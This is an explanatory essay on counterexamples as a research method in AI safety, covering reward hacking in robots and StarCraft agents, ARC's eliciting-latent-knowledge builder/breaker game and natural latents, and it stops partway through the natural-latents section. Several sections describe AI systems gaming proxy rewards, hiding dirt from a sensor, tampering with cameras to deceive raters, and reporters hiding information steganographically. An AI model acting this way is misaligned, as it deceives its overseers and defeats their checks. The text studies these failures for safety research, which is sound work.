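# Counterexamples as a research method in agent foundations and machine learning safety

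## What a counterexample is and what it can show

A counterexample is a case that satisfies a claim's conditions but violates its conclusion. Mathematicians use counterexamples against conjectures, philosophers use them against definitions, and AI safety researchers use them against proposals for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Researchers in agent foundations and machine learning safety rely heavily on the method. Those in agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals, beliefs and choices are, because the answers bear on alignment. Those in machine learning safety study what trained systems learn to pursue, what goes on inside them and how they behave when tested. In both areas, one researcher (the builder) often proposes a theory, an objective, an explanation or a test, and another (the breaker) looks for a case in which it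 fails.

### A robot that spills rubbish

Suppose a robot tidies a room with ten pieces of rubbish on the floor and earns one point for each piece it drops in the bin. Binning a piece takes two steps, tipping the bin out onto the floor takes one, and the shift lasts fifty steps. The designer claims that, of any two ways the robot could behave, the one that earns more points leaves less rubbish on the floor. A robot that clears the floor once and then stops earns ten points in twenty steps and leaves the floor clean. Another robot clears the floor and tips out the bin, does both again, and uses its last eight steps to bin four more pieces. It earns 24 points and leaves six pieces on the floor.

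The designer's sentence about points and rubbish is the claim. Its conditions are whatever the designer took as given: the ten pieces, the fifty steps, and the moves open to the robot, including tipping the bin. A breaking case is any constructed case that somebody offers against a proposal. The spilling robot is one, and it is also a true counterexample because it meets all the conditions and still contradicts the conclusion. A repair changes the claim or the method to handle a known counterexample. The designer could deduct a point for each piece that leaves the bin. The spilling robot would then drop to four points while the tidy one kept its ten, so the tidy robot would rank higher.

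The theory behind this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell, who worked out in 1999 how to give a learning agent extra rewards without creating a loop of this kind. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains that their method assigns a number, the potential, to every state of the environment and rewards the agent with the discounted change in potential at each move. An agent that returns to the state where it began gains nothing from the cycle. In the tidying example, the potential can be the number of pieces in the bin, so the robot gains nothing by spilling and refilling, even in ways nobody has thought of. A designer who had only forbidden tipping would need a new fix once the robot learned to lift pieces out one at a time.

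The repaired claim may still be false. A robot that can tear paper could shred one newspaper into twenty scraps, bin them for twenty points and leave the other nine pieces of litter. This is a counterexample only if the claim's conditions allow tearing. If the designer never listed which actions the robot can take, the claim is too vague to settle.

The example is based on a sentence in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) about a robot that creates messes because it earns reward for cleaning them. The points in the example are a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the robot optimises in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy objective while failing at what the designer meant it to measure. Trained agents do this too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team rewarded agents in the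 strategy game StarCraft II for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. One race of enemies regrows its shields, so the agents learned to hold back, let the shields recover and shoot them down again. After the team patched this, the agents found a way to break the game simulator.

Behaviour that looks the same can have a different cause, though. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent kept picking up and dropping a piece of metal until its hundred steps ran out. Only the first contact carried a reward, so repeating the action earned nothing. The case counts against the idea that an early bonus helps an agent finish its task, and it should not be grouped with the shield farmers.

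### Always, usually and sometimes

A universal claim covers every case that meets its conditions, so one case where it fails refutes it. Favourable cases cannot establish the claim unless someone can check every case it covers. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made refutability central to his account of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* uses the example of the claim that all swans are white, which no one can conclusively verify.

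In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trains a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot's reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the robot can raise the count by picking dirt up or by putting a rug over it. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 on the sensor, used the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin. This counterexample refutes the claim that an agent trained on this sensor will always clean the room. It does not show how often training ends this way, since Osei trained on a single layout and limits the findings to it. Osei also compared two hand-written policies on twenty random layouts. The one that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and the honest one averaged 23.9, so the sensor's blind spot exists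 across layouts, but the comparison does not show whether a learning agent would exploit it on them.

The repair in the same study needs equally careful interpretation. Osei added a penalty for using the rug and for holding undelivered dirt at the end. The new robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. But it had also trained for 800 episodes, with half of each training batch coming from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the penalty alone.

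A single failure does not refute a claim about how often a system fails. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for AI systems that learn by arguing against each other before a judge. One of its key claims is that, near an equilibrium of the debate game, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand and the system errs at exactly that rate, a random sample of a thousand questions will contain at least one mistake about 63 per cent of the time, so finding one is very weak evidence against the claim. Finding five would be strong evidence, because five or more mistakes would appear in fewer than four such samples in a thousand.

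The sample has to be random. A breaker who hunts for mistakes can collect hundreds of them and learn nothing about the error rate, because the search selects for them. The breaker may do better against another claim in the same safety case, that a system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. This claim is universal, so one scenario in which a single rare mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe would refute it, even if the error rate is exactly what the developer promised.

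A single failure cannot refute an existential claim, which says that something sometimes happens or that some method exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of unicorns: not seeing one here does not show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, the spilling robot and the rug example do not refute the claim "Some reward function gets a cleaning robot to clean", and neither would any number of further failures, because each concerns only one reward function. A long run of failures may be a good reason to spend the money on something else, but refuting the claim requires a proof that covers every candidate.

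### Existence proofs, impossibility theorems and long odds

An existence proof shows that a failure can occur, but not how often. Every counterexample includes an existence proof, but it must also contradict a claim. If nobody thought the failure was impossible, demonstrating it doesn't refute anything, though the demonstration may still be useful. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes building models that show a dangerous failure so that researchers can study it, and describes a trade-off between demonstrating the failure at all and studying how it arises naturally in a realistic setting. Training a model to deceive shows that a model can deceive, but the more the researcher had to intervene to produce the deception, the less evidence it provides about whether ordinary training would produce it.

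An impossibility theorem can refute an existential claim because it covers every case of some kind. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved one about proxy objectives in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. According to the summary in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a proxy is unhackable if and only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Taken literally, this summary has a counterexample. If the true reward is not constant, a proxy equal to twice the true reward is not constant either, but no agent can exploit it because both rewards rank all behaviour the same way. The theorem also requires that the two rewards rank some behaviours differently.

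The theorem also needs an agent that can randomise, as a small version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning-robot example shows. The robot chooses which rooms to clean, and they call the proxy hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms such that the proxy reward is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other. Suppose the proxy gives one point for the study and one for the kitchen, while the owner values the study at one and the kitchen at two. No two sets of rooms are ranked in opposite orders, so this imperfect proxy is not hackable. Now suppose the robot can choose at random. If it cleans both rooms 60 per cent of the time and otherwise neither, it scores 1.2 points on average and is worth 1.8 to the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen alone, it scores 1 and is worth 2. The worse policy now gets the higher proxy reward. The theorem shows only that an exploit exists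 for every proxy it covers, not whether a learning agent will find it or how much harm it would do.

An argument that a failure is unlikely can help defend a builder's claim about how often a proposal fails, but not a claim that it never fails. For example, if a failure requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of one half, it has about a three per cent chance of happening. A breaker does not make the failure more probable by describing it in vivid detail. Some theorists avoid arguments about probability by adopting a worst-case standard, under which a proposal fails if it fails in any case consistent with its assumptions, however unlikely.

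### Where the habit came from

Counterexamples have been used longest in mathematics. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) retells the history of Euler's formula as a classroom dialogue. According to the formula, the number of vertices of a solid with flat faces, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The mathematician Lhuilier published this counterexample in 1812–13, after noticing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. One pupil in the dialogue replies that nested cubes were never a polyhedron, a response Lakatos called monster-barring. He also distinguished global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture, from local ones, which refute a step in its proof. The ordinary cube is a local counterexample. The proof flattens its surface,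 cuts it into triangles and removes them one by one, assuming that each removal also takes away at least one edge. Removing a triangle from the middle takes away no edges, yet Euler's formula still holds for the cube. Similarly, a counterexample can refute an argument for a safety method even though the method works.

The model counterexample in analytic philosophy comes from Gettier's three-page article *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). It argues against the definition that a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. In Gettier's example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief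 is justified and true, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge. The case refutes the universal claim that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, but leaves open the definition's other universal claim, that knowledge requires justified true belief. Pourghannad and Hosseini, in *The Counterexample Method and Armchair Philosophy*, describe the general form as a case that meets every condition in a definition but is not an instance of the thing defined, though they doubt that intuitions about such cases can refute a theory.

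A security review can prove that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, according to Schneier (1999) in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*. He describes a client with no training who designed his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day, the corrected version in two days, and the third version as well, but did not break the fourth within the forty hours specified in the contract. In *Schneier's Law*, he writes that anyone can design a cipher that he himself cannot break, and notes that Charles Babbage made much the same complaint in 1864. Cryptographers came to treat breaking systems as a professional qualification, and Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* applied this view to AI alignment, advising newcomers to demonstrate competence by exposing flaws in existing solutions before trying to solve whole problems. A commenter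 on the same page disputes the parallel. The commenter thinks that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result available for ciphers, but that researchers can say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment.

### What counts as failure

AI safety researchers look for counterexamples to four kinds of target, and what counts as failure depends on the target. A decision theory, a rule for what an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, fails when it recommends a plainly bad choice in a situation it covers. An objective fails when an agent can score higher on it while doing worse at what the designer wanted. An interpretation of a neural network is an account of what some part of the network computes. It fails when the network does not behave as the account predicts, or when the same analysis yields an equally good account of a network with nothing to find, such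 as an untrained one. The second test is called a baseline comparison. An evaluation fails when a system passes despite having the fault being tested for, and a defence fails when an attacker gets through. The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

We can reach some of these verdicts more firmly than others. Osei could count deliveries to the bin, but whether a choice is plainly bad is a matter of judgement, and competent philosophers may disagree. Interpretability had a more basic problem. According to *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, people for a while studied the internals of models and claimed to understand them better, but it was unclear whether their tools taught them anything they could not have learned from the models' outputs. A breaker can't easily show that an interpretation fails when nobody has settled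 what failure would look like. One response was to build deliberately flawed models, so that researchers would know what a working tool should find.

### Breaking and building

How much of the progress in these fields came from breaking proposals, and how much from building them, matters to anyone deciding what to work on or fund. The answer depends on what counts as progress, which here means a gain that other researchers can use. That gain may be a constructive result (a method, theorem, definition or tool that does something no earlier one did) or a well-supported answer to whether some claim holds. A refutation is worth more when people were relying on the claim. The number of broken proposals is a poor measure of progress, since weak proposals are easy to make and refute.

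Even in small cases, it is hard to divide credit between a counterexample and the work that follows it. The robot in Osei's study hid dirt under rugs, and Osei then defined a cost that counts rug use and undelivered dirt. Osei proved that in every episode the gain on the sensor equals the number of deliveries plus this cost. If a designer caps the cost at K, deliveries can fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. Osei used a penalty in the experiments and left training with a hard cap to future work. The exploit gave Osei something definite to count, but without the proof it would have remained an anecdote. Similarly, the cipher made by Schneier's client was broken and repaired three times, after which any remaining flaws were harder to find.

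## Stating a safety proposal so that it can be broken

Anyone can check the tidying robot by counting the rubbish left on the floor. Critics have no similar measure for a proposal to train AI systems far more capable than today's, and if the proposal is vague, its builder can answer every objection by changing what it means. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), developed a way to test such proposals on paper.

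In 2021 he set out what a proposal has to claim. The training method must avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives the people who run it and resists their attempts to correct it. It must do so no matter what neural networks turn out to learn or how they behave in new situations. It must also be competitive, meaning that a developer who uses it gets a system about as capable as one trained without regard for safety, and not much more expensive. Otherwise a builder could win by proposing a system too weak to do harm. Because the claim is universal, a single plausible case of misalignment or ruinous expense is enough to reject it.

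### From a proposal to a failure story

Christiano plays both builder and breaker. He proposes a training algorithm, then tells a story in which developers use it and the resulting system deceives them. He adds detail about what the model learned, why training favoured it, and how the harm came about. If the details contradict each other or known facts, he discards the story. If the story depends on something he is willing to rule out, he writes down that exclusion as an assumption about the world. Otherwise, he repairs the algorithm or looks for another.

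When he can't think of a failure story, he makes the algorithm more precise, because a precise algorithm is easier to break. If he has fully specified an algorithm and still cannot break it, it is ready for experiments. When every algorithm fails and he has no new ideas, he tries to merge the failure stories into one argument that the problem has no solution. He would also count such an argument as a success, because it would show which extra facts about the world any working method has to rely on.

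Christiano illustrates the procedure with three algorithms, the second and third each responding to the failure of the one before. The simplest uses human feedback. Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show after any sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for the actions with the best-rated videos. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways that no rater could recognise, then using it to make the cameras show convincing false scenes. These scenes can look better than any real future, so the search selects a plan that produces them. Christiano thought this likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and his procedure does not require a failure to be certain.

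Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants, which divide a hard judgement into smaller ones and point out consequences that people would miss. In the failure story, gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, may have tried a vast number of possible models of physics before finding a good one. The assistants cannot repeat that search or divide it into pieces, and its intermediate results are too many to store. The finished model can predict what code is running on a computer that no camera shows, but the raters cannot access that information. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, and those who trust it are again exposed to tampered cameras.

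Imitative generalisation searches among models of the world that a person could understand with help, and picks the one that seems most plausible to that person and also lets them predict the data. In Christiano's first failure story, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera data off the simulation. To predict as well as this AI, the person would need all the facts about atoms. To recognise people or diamonds in the simulation, they would also need a glossary saying which arrangements of atoms those are. The search favours leaving the glossary out, because adding one 1,000 bits long makes the model less probable at the outset by a factor of 2 to the power 1,000 and doesn't improve any prediction.

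This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. The AI would have to reason about some things in a rougher, higher-level way. Christiano rebuilt the story around an AI whose concepts are only finer-grained than ours, or alien to us. This version still lacks the glossary and contradicts nothing he knows, so he went back to repairing the algorithm.

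### Reasons for a worst-case standard

Christiano's reasons for the worst-case standard are largely practical. It is easier to think of one way for an algorithm to fail than to work out how it will usually behave, so a researcher can get through many ideas quickly. The researcher can also use toy cases, because an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in them too, and doesn't need to forecast what future AI will look like. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) add in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a method that works on human-level systems may stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another.

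He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He said the estimate rests on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of them is that problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. He concedes that his problem is much less exact than those. A theorist can write down every vertex and edge of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

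Surviving the game would not prove that a method is safe. Christiano expected to have, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them. Schneier's firm had the same kind of evidence for its client's fourth cipher, but from a shorter period.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and his co-authors applied the method to the problem of training a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that no sensor shows. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the vault's camera would show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions expected to get the best ratings. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show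 a diamond that is no longer there, and the video would still look perfect.

The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computations, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. The builder therefore adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

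To break this strategy, Christiano and colleagues specify that the predictor and the humans both use Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one variable for where the diamond is. The builder hopes to get a direct translator, a reporter that finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and reports its location. The breaker describes a human simulator, a reporter that infers what a person watching would believe, using only the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

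If the diamond is untouched, both reporters answer that it is in the room. If a thief takes it in full view, both answer that it is gone. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for people to notice, and the training data cannot include those cases because people would label them wrongly. Both reporters therefore make no errors in training, and more examples of the same kind will not distinguish them. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

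The case refutes the claim that this training always produces an honest reporter, but gradient descent might still find the direct translator. Real networks also don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. The three researchers reply that a network could reason this way about some things, and that a strategy meant for every possible predictor must work on this one too. The argument does not refute the weaker claim that the strategy works on the networks people actually train.

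"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also restricts which counterexamples the breaker may use. The model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and have the information to know that the answer is wrong. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the real one qualifies, but replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether that was theft.

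The builder next proposes letting a human operator tamper with the vault and label the result, so that the labels contain facts an onlooker would miss. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the onlooker now makes errors in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an onlooker careful enough to check all hundred. This reporter makes no errors in training, but it fails when the AI exploits a physical effect that no human knows about. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but gradient descent may acquire knowledge far more easily than anyone can explain it, and the method has to stay competitive. Imitative generalisation still has the problem that the best model of the world may contain no variable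 for diamonds.

Since better data did not solve the problem, the builder tries penalising some property of the reporter itself. One version penalises computing time, because a human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning while a direct translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up results may take longer than simulating a person, provided the training questions are easy enough. This counterexample is much weaker than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of questions hard enough to give the direct translator the advantage, so they left the idea open. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

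### Two proposals from the contest

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ELK proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts about 90 per cent of the entries into families according to the counterexamples that break them.

More than a dozen entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the numbers inside the predictor. A direct translator passes on real information about the predictor's state, while a human simulator passes on only what the video already suggests. The breaker's first reply is steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. If the reporter can word each answer in sixteen equivalent ways, its choice of wording carries four bits per answer, so a thousand answers can carry 4,000 bits without saying anything true about the diamond. The reporter can also hide information in its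 answers to questions whose true answers people don't know.

The entrants repaired this by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring all its answers to fit together. The harder counterexample gets around both rules. Many worlds are consistent with what the camera shows, and the reporter can choose one of them as its code and describe that world consistently. The code might use details such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A builder can ban questions with no bearing on the vault, but whether someone has tampered with the camera is also a detail that the video leaves open. The code could then determine the reporter's answer to the one question that matters. ARC did not show that such a code is always practical to compute, and described this as a pessimistic assumption beyond those that the earlier counterexamples needed.

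Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. A thief might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the tenth takes about two milliseconds and falls between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. The human simulator reports a theft for each of the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

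This fails if small changes in the predictor's state represent large changes in the world. For example, a predictor might represent the world in sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them would reverse its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would have to change abruptly. The builder could try to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, such as one in which the world's next state always varies smoothly with its current state. But the world itself has sharp transitions. A tiny difference in speed can determine whether a ball rolling up a ridge goes over or rolls back, so an honest answer about where it ends up must change abruptly too. The Alignment Research Center knew of no definition of smoothness that favours the direct translator in such cases, but it had not proved that none exists.

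### How improbable a counterexample may be

By this stage the breaker is relying on predictors that store sentences and reporters that communicate in code, and a builder may reasonably ask how likely these are. Whether the likelihood matters depends on why the breaker assumed the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) points out that researchers conflate several reasons for doing so. If something is searching for a weakness, one may be enough, however rare it is among all the possibilities, but if a process with no such aim picks from a range of outcomes, it matters how common the bad ones are.

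The ELK story contains both situations. The system searches for actions with highly rated videos, so a single undetectable way of tampering can be enough to cause a disaster. Gradient descent, however, is not a search for a dishonest reporter, and it matters a great deal whether it produces one in half of all training runs or in one in a million. To insist on the worst case for gradient descent, a breaker needs another of Shlegeris's reasons, which is that a solution designed for pessimistic conditions also works in easier ones. For the same reason, cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does.

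Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, adapted the game to claims about probability. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), he asks the builder to give an argument and state its assumptions, which should be as few and as plausible as possible. Every step must be sound, and the conclusion must be a meaningful guarantee of safety. The builder may conclude that a disaster is improbable rather than impossible, but must then state the assumptions that make it improbable. If the breaker finds an unlikely counterexample, both players estimate its probability and consider whether it belongs to a large family of similar cases that together are too likely to ignore.

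Demski also measures how many assumptions can fail before no argument for safety is left. Suppose a builder has three assumptions and three separate arguments, each using a different pair of them. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, each argument has an 81 per cent chance that both its assumptions are true, and there is about a 97 per cent chance that this holds for at least one argument. Demski warns that a builder who counts weak arguments can overstate how many assumptions can safely fail.

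He thinks of the game as cooperative. The builder guards against rejecting good plans, and the breaker guards against accepting bad ones. The breaker's statements are not predictions. For example, a breaker might say that a reward-trained agent might seize control of its own reward signal. This means that the reward signal alone cannot rule out such an agent, but he says outsiders could take it as a forecast.

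In the comments, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the method leads people to accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network that first learns by imitation and then earns rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the network might learn to model the training process and pursue the reward itself. Turner conjectured that the network has no detailed model of its own training at the start, so early rewards would strengthen its concept of a diamond and a reward-seeking circuit would never develop. He accepted that he might be wrong, but he thought researchers should investigate which training conditions produce the failure before they give up on simple reward training.

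Demski replied that a breaking case should lower a researcher's estimate of an approach but not rule it out, and that the researcher should return to it when the alternatives look worse. A builder can also answer a counterexample by running an experiment, and can ignore one that is unlikely enough. For example, if a plan fails only if every coin lands tails, the breaker's counterexample may be worrying with ten coins, but the builder can ignore it with billions.

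Turner agreed that a game played this way would be productive, and said he had been criticising the practice as he remembered it. His objection still applies to the worst-case version, which does not allow the reply "that is very unlikely". The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its description of its method that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

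The two still disagreed about how far experiments can settle such questions. Demski doubted that we can learn much about far more capable networks by testing today's. A large enough network might contain the beginnings of a reward-seeking circuit by chance, and training would then have to select against it. Turner expected training to favor simpler circuits. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve the problem, but nobody had found one.

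### When to stop building

If any plausible story is allowed, a breaker can tell the same one about every proposal: the developers failed to foresee some circumstance, the model learned a rule that works everywhere except there, and then the circumstance arose. One reader raised this with Christiano and asked how his own stories were different. Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening and explain how, for example why this rule in this circumstance makes the system kill someone. He asks for more detail wherever the story looks weak, but only a limited number of times, because nobody could fully specify a billion-parameter model. After that he accepts the story as plausible. Christiano agreed that this takes discretion, and the reader doubted that he himself could reproduce Christiano's judgements.

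Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, but his history with iterated amplification suggests that he did not always stop building when he had such a story. Around 2016, people were already asking how the method could translate between two languages using helpers who knew only one of them. Christiano could more or less tell a failure story by then, yet until mid-2017 he thought that something like the method might work without many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He explained that he had moved to applied work in the meantime and had been unsure what worst-case safety required. He also saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a great deal and replacing it.

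Demski gives the breaker a more usable sign, which is the kind of objection that remains. If only fiddly, technical objections are left, the informal plan is plausible on its own terms and the builder should write it out more exactly. If the whole plan looks doomed, the breaker should look for a counterexample that also defeats as many similar plans as possible, so that the builder doesn't return with a slight variation.

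### ARC's work since the contest

ARC's later work relies less on stories and more on calculation. After the contest it published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described this formalisation as an open problem central to its approach to ELK at the time. By 2026 its researchers were trying to make what they call mechanistic estimates of a network's behaviour, which are based on its internal parameters and don't assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

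Michael Winer illustrates the idea with prime numbers in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Each whole number has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 40. An ordinary sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. The mechanistic estimate rests on the presumption that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so the unchecked numbers count as zero. It divides 40 by the full billion and gets about 0.00000004. The presumption could be wrong, but it does not depend on the sample being typical. This matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well in every test.

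The central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the matching sampling principle, is that for every network architecture and every level of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that kind. The conjecture is more exact than any failure story, but a poor estimator would not refute it, because a better one might exist. A breaker would have to prove that for some architecture and level of precision, no mechanistic estimator does as well as sampling. So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of layered network, with random parameters. It has opened a public challenge to improve on its methods for these networks.

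Trained networks are harder because an estimator has to account for the structure that training gives them. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Worst-case reasoning still shapes the plan. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a model's parameters could be scrambled in the same way, inspecting the finished model would not help, so ARC intends to watch the structure form during training. A project closer to the original ELK problem, detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold, and Winer says he cannot begin to explain how it would work.

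Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. He now thinks the large majority of alignment research should go into scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods, a division Turner might well accept.

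The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

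## Searching for a counterexample to a theorem

Deciding whether one of Christiano's failure stories is plausible takes judgement, but a single calculation can refute a theorem because its conditions and conclusion are exact. In 2025, two pairs of researchers came across numbers that contradicted the same theorem in agent foundations, and both pairs at first attributed the contradiction to computer error.

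The theorem was part of John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask what would guarantee such a translation between humans and AI systems, between people from different cultures, or between an old scientific theory and its successor. Agreement on predictions does not guarantee it, because two models can make exactly the same predictions using quite different concepts.

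### What makes a latent natural

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed. For example, suppose a gas has settled to an even temperature, and let X and Y be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of it. The temperature is a latent, Λ (lambda), that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X does not help predict Y once Λ is known. The second, redundancy, is that Λ can be worked out from either X or Y alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called natural.

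The deterministic redundancy condition, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), requires each observation alone to determine Λ. The weaker, stochastic condition requires only that, given one observation, the other provides no further information about Λ. Suppose the observations are two chunks of a gas, and Λ is the gas's temperature together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. The deterministic condition fails because neither chunk reveals the result of the toss. The stochastic condition holds because the second chunk provides no information about Λ beyond what the first provides.

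The symbols for these conditions come from information theory. H(Λ|X) is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ to someone who knows X, and I(X;Y|Λ) is the number of bits that X provides about Y to someone who knows Λ. With a permitted error of ε, the conditions are:

- mediation: I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε
- stochastic redundancy: I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε
- deterministic redundancy: H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε

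Deterministic redundancy makes translation possible. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y, and each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. Alice's latent is also deterministically redundant, so she can compute it from X alone or from Y alone. Given Bob's latent, X and Y are independent, so Alice's two computations are independent too. But they always give the same answer, so Bob's latent must determine that answer. Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X itself as his latent, or Y, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be computed from either one alone.

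A stochastic latent gives a weaker guarantee, because Bob has no reason to know about Alice's coin toss. A note published with *Natural Latents* describes an earlier version of the paper that used stochastic latents and carried an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. That version used them because they are more general. If every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good, the paper could use the cleaner deterministic latents without losing generality.

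The theorem is easy to prove when no error is allowed, but this exact version often covers only trivial latents. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that when two observations are jointly Gaussian and imperfectly correlated, the only exact natural latents carry no information about them. A useful theorem would have to cover approximate latents.

### A proof with a bound of nine

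In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent has error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error of perhaps two or three times ε.

This conjecture is hard to refute by example because it requires only that some good deterministic latent exist. One reader built a case from random bits in which seven natural candidates all had more than five times the stochastic latent's error, but an eighth, found later, had only about 2.5 times that error.

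Four months later the two researchers announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". A reader illustrated the result with a room whose temperature determines whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin after the mirror, though you still don't know it in degrees. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror changes.

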